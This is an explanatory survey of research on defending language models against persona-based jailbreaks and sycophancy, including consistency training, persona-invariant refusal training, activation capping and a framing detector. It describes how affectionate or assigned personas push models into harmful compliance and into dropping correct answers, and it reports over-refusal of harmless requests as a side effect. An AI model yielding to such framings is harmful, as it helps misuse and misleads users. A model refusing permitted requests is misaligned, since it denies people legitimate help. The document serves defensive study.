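A developer can defend a model against devoted personas without first establishing why they work. Several defences try to make the model give the same answer however a request is framed, which would help whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters more for the effect on ordinary users. Ignoring a love story that has no bearing on the request does no harm, but people also mention feelings and relationships because they are relevant, and a model that ignores those will sometimes give worse answers.

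### Answering a framed request like a plain one

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a plain prompt and a wrapped version of it alike. In the basketball example, the plain prompt would ask who will win the tournament, and the wrapped prompt would tell the model that it adores the user before asking the same question. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues, compares two ways of doing this.

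In the output-level version, the model answers the plain prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it to give that same answer to the wrapped one. The activation-level version changes the model's internal state instead, by minimising:

loss = average of ‖a(wrapped) − a(plain)‖²

Here a(plain) is the original model's activations on the plain prompt, and a(wrapped) is those of the model in training on the wrapped prompt. The average covers every layer, but only the words that both prompts end with, such as the basketball question. Before training anything, the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into the wrapped one while running a small Gemma model. The model then avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user 86% of the time, up from 49%.

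For sycophancy, the user in each wrapped prompt stated a preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 27B avoided that answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after the output-level version and 80.1% after the activation-level one, and became no less accurate on plain questions. For jailbreaks, the researchers used harmful requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model:

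| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Complied with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | Complied with harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | Answered harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output-level | 89.2% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-level | 86.7% | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

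Output-level training almost eliminated compliance with the harmful requests in ClearHarm, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Those requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the loss in everyday use would presumably be smaller. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce the loss.

The researchers ran separate training for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so the first column of the table describes different models from the rest. The method's success on both problems therefore doesn't show that they have a common cause. A better test would be to train a model only on the sycophancy pairs, then count how often it refuses harmful requests from devoted users.

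One result counts slightly against a common cause for sycophancy and jailbreaks. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level and activation-level training reduced sycophancy about equally, but output-level training cut compliance on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%, while activation-level training cut it only to 72.4%. If a single tendency caused both problems, one might expect two methods that weaken it equally to work equally well against jailbreaks. The gap may also have a technical cause, since some jailbreaks add text after the request, which leaves activation-level training very little shared ending to train on.

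Both versions depend on the model answering the plain prompt properly. If it already complies with the plain request, the training will only make it comply more consistently.

### Refusing in any persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, apply a similar idea to assigned characters. They argue that a model should be equally likely to answer a harmful request safely with or without a persona, although the persona can still change its style. To train this, they penalise:

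KL(π(· | q), π(· | p, q))

The first term is the model's probabilities for answers to a harmful request q, and the second is its probabilities when persona p is added. The penalty grows when the persona makes the model's usual answers, mostly refusals, less likely. The researchers hold the first term fixed so that training moves the answers with the persona toward those without it, rather than the reverse. They combine this penalty with preference training that favours refusals and with ordinary examples meant to keep the model useful.

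They then tested two small models with personas that neither had been trained on. Across seven sets of harmful requests, average compliance fell from 60.1% to 5.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest of the training alone lowered the rates to 9.9% and 7.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new penalty. The test personas were based on personality types, so a character defined by love for the user might be harder to defend against.

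Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% in the Qwen model and from 12.8% to 17.9% in the Llama model. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) also reports that assigned traits can change whether a model refuses, and that training can reduce the effect.

A persona can also make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a "Safety Monitor" persona that raised refusals of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. A company offering a tutor for young children might reasonably want a character that refuses more than the model does without a persona. For such uses, it may be better to train a model so that a persona can raise its refusal rate for harmful requests but never lower it.

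### Keeping the model near its assistant character

If a devoted persona works by moving a model out of its assistant character, a developer could limit how far the model can move. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, they replace the activations h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the model is at 5, nothing changes. If the model is at −1, the formula adds 3v, which moves it to 2.

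The researchers set the cap's threshold, τ, near the ordinary assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With that reduction, a model that had given harmful answers to 70% of the prompts would still do so for about 28%. The researchers chose their settings partly based on results from these same tests, so the cap might perform worse on new ones.

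In one conversation, the capped Qwen still played a broker of illegal financial information, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations with vulnerable users. In one, a user confided a traumatic experience, and the uncapped Qwen presented itself as a uniquely understanding companion. They report that capping reduced harmful behaviour across these case studies, but the conversations are too few to show how often it would do so.

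Capping a model's activations could mainly disadvantage people who don't write in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3-32B's ordinary assistant state lies in 31 languages. English was the only one in which it lay above a cap set from English conversations. In the other 30, the cap would change the model's behaviour even on ordinary requests, generally most in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this makes the answers worse, and they relied on machine translation that no person had checked. They suggest a separate cap for each language.

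Developers can also train a model to keep its identity, without intervening while it runs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection holds that its Beam model should never lose its identity as an AI assistant, a priority second only to safety. Reflection trained Beam on ordinary questions about what it is and on hostile attempts to change its identity, and a judge scored the answers.

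### Detecting an unusual framing

A developer can screen prompts without changing the model. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat a prompt as a goal plus a framing. They assume that a model adds up considerations for and against complying, and that the framing changes how much each one counts.

This resembles the earlier formula in which the pulls towards helpfulness and approval compete with refusal training. Farzam and colleagues assumed this decision rule and did not measure any weights, so their work doesn't test whether approval can outweigh refusal training.

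To detect suspicious framings, researchers first had GPT-4.1 write many prompts with the same goal but different framings, or the same framing but different goals. They then used these prompts to train a small network to convert a model's activations into one set of numbers for the goal and another for the framing. The network only partly separated the two, because in Llama 3 8B the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers and the goal explained 18%.

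The FrameShield detector compares a new prompt's framing with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual enough. One version classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier method.

The detector's threshold is set so that about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it. If 10 out of 10,000 people are attempting a jailbreak, it would flag about 500 honest users and at most 10 jailbreakers. People in distress could be flagged more often, because the detector looks for unusual framing and a frightened person may write in an unusual way. But a flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. A second model could check what a flagged user wants, which would take some time and computing power but spare most honest users a refusal.

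### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

A model that never changes its answer is hard to manipulate, but users can't correct it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured both resistance to manipulation and openness to correction with a test called DuET-PD. A model first answered a multiple-choice question. If it was right, a simulated user argued for a wrong answer over three turns, and if it was wrong, the user argued for the right one.

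The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One rewarded it only for resisting misleading arguments, while the other also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections.

| Training | Right safety answers abandoned | Wrong safety answers corrected | Right knowledge answers abandoned | Wrong knowledge answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Resistance only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
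| Both | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Resistance training alone made the model almost impossible to correct on safety questions. Training on both kinds of argument worked much better on those questions, but the model still gave up about three quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions. With only a system prompt telling it to be cautious, the model gave up 81% of its right answers on safety questions, far more than with either kind of training.

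The same study gives some reason to doubt that emotion is an especially powerful tactic. Appeals to hope, fear or guilt were the least effective of the six kinds of argument tested. In the open models, they changed about 66% of right answers, while repeating the wrong answer changed 76%. But these appeals were about the subject of the question, and none expressed love for the model. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also out of date, and they were choosing from a list of answers, which is different from refusing a request.

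DuET-PD's approach comes closer than consistency training to meeting the needs of both a devoted user and an honest one. The model has to learn which parts of a message are good reasons, and it can't learn this if every training example rewards it for standing firm.

### Two untested alternatives

Ackles and Whitson object to relying on greater attunement to users, but their objection applies less to the defences above, which mostly train or check refusals directly.

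One of two other proposed directions draws on educators such as Paulo Freire and Maria Montessori, and would let a model develop its own moral grounding through dialogue in which both sides learn. It isn't clear how this would work in practice, since a developer would still have to decide which of the model's conclusions to reinforce.

Another possible defence draws on research with people, in which community support is among the strongest protections against coercive control. A model could consult copies of itself that are talking to other users, and periodically bring its values back into line with theirs. The copies would have the same weights and weaknesses, but they wouldn't be exposed to the devoted persona. They would serve much the same purpose as the plain prompt in consistency training, except that the comparison would happen during the conversation. The drawback would also be the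 same, since a copy that doesn't see the conversation may miss a fact that justifies a different answer.

Ackles and Whitson haven't tested either proposal, and they acknowledge that both raise questions of privacy and practicality.

### People who mean no harm

Consistency training could teach a model to ignore relevant facts along with emotion. A developer might pair the message from the frightened user who took a second dose of medicine by mistake with a general question about double doses. A model trained to answer both alike would learn to ignore the mistaken dose as well as the fear. As with a matched control, the two prompts should differ only in the fear. Irpan and colleagues recognise the general risk that a model might learn to ignore too much.

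The over-refusal figures for these defences mostly come from requests that look harmful because of their subject or wording, not because the user is upset. They are therefore a poor measure of how often models refuse harmless requests from upset users. A model could score well and still refuse a grieving person who makes an ordinary request in an emotional way.

Someone who talks to an affectionate character for company may not need any answer that the model should refuse. They may only need the character to stay much the same. Li and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging for this user, because the models scored about as well at role-play after training as before. Their empathy scores were unchanged in the Qwen model (3.20) and slightly lower in the Llama model (2.80, down from 2.84). However, the test covered role-play in general, not romantic role-play over months.

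Identity training like Beam's could be compatible with companionship too, if it only requires the model to admit that it is an AI when a user sincerely asks. If the judge penalised every departure from the assistant's usual manner, the companion would probably disappear along with the jailbreak. With any of these defences, a developer would still have to decide how much romance to allow and when to discourage a user from relying on a character. A model could refuse every harmful request and still play a companion that encourages a lonely person to see fewer people.

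### Warm in tone and firm in refusal

A model can apparently be warm and still refuse. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth refused plain harmful requests about as often as the originals. Li and colleagues' models became much harder to jailbreak with hardly any loss of empathy in role-play. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini often stayed in character while leaving out the harmful content, and did so more often after activation-level training than after output-level training. A devoted character could likewise stay affectionate while refusing to help.

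But these studies measured warmth and refusal separately, or reported the two together only in examples. They don't show how often a model refuses warmly when a user says that refusing would break their heart. A very affectionate refusal could also make a lonely user more attached to the character, even though it would score well for warmth.

A more useful test would give each model harmful requests from affectionate users, and honest requests that each come in an emotional and a plain version. Comparing the two versions would show how many extra refusals the emotion caused. People could rate the refusals separately for kindness and clarity, because a vague answer may seem kind but leave the user unsure whether the model has refused.
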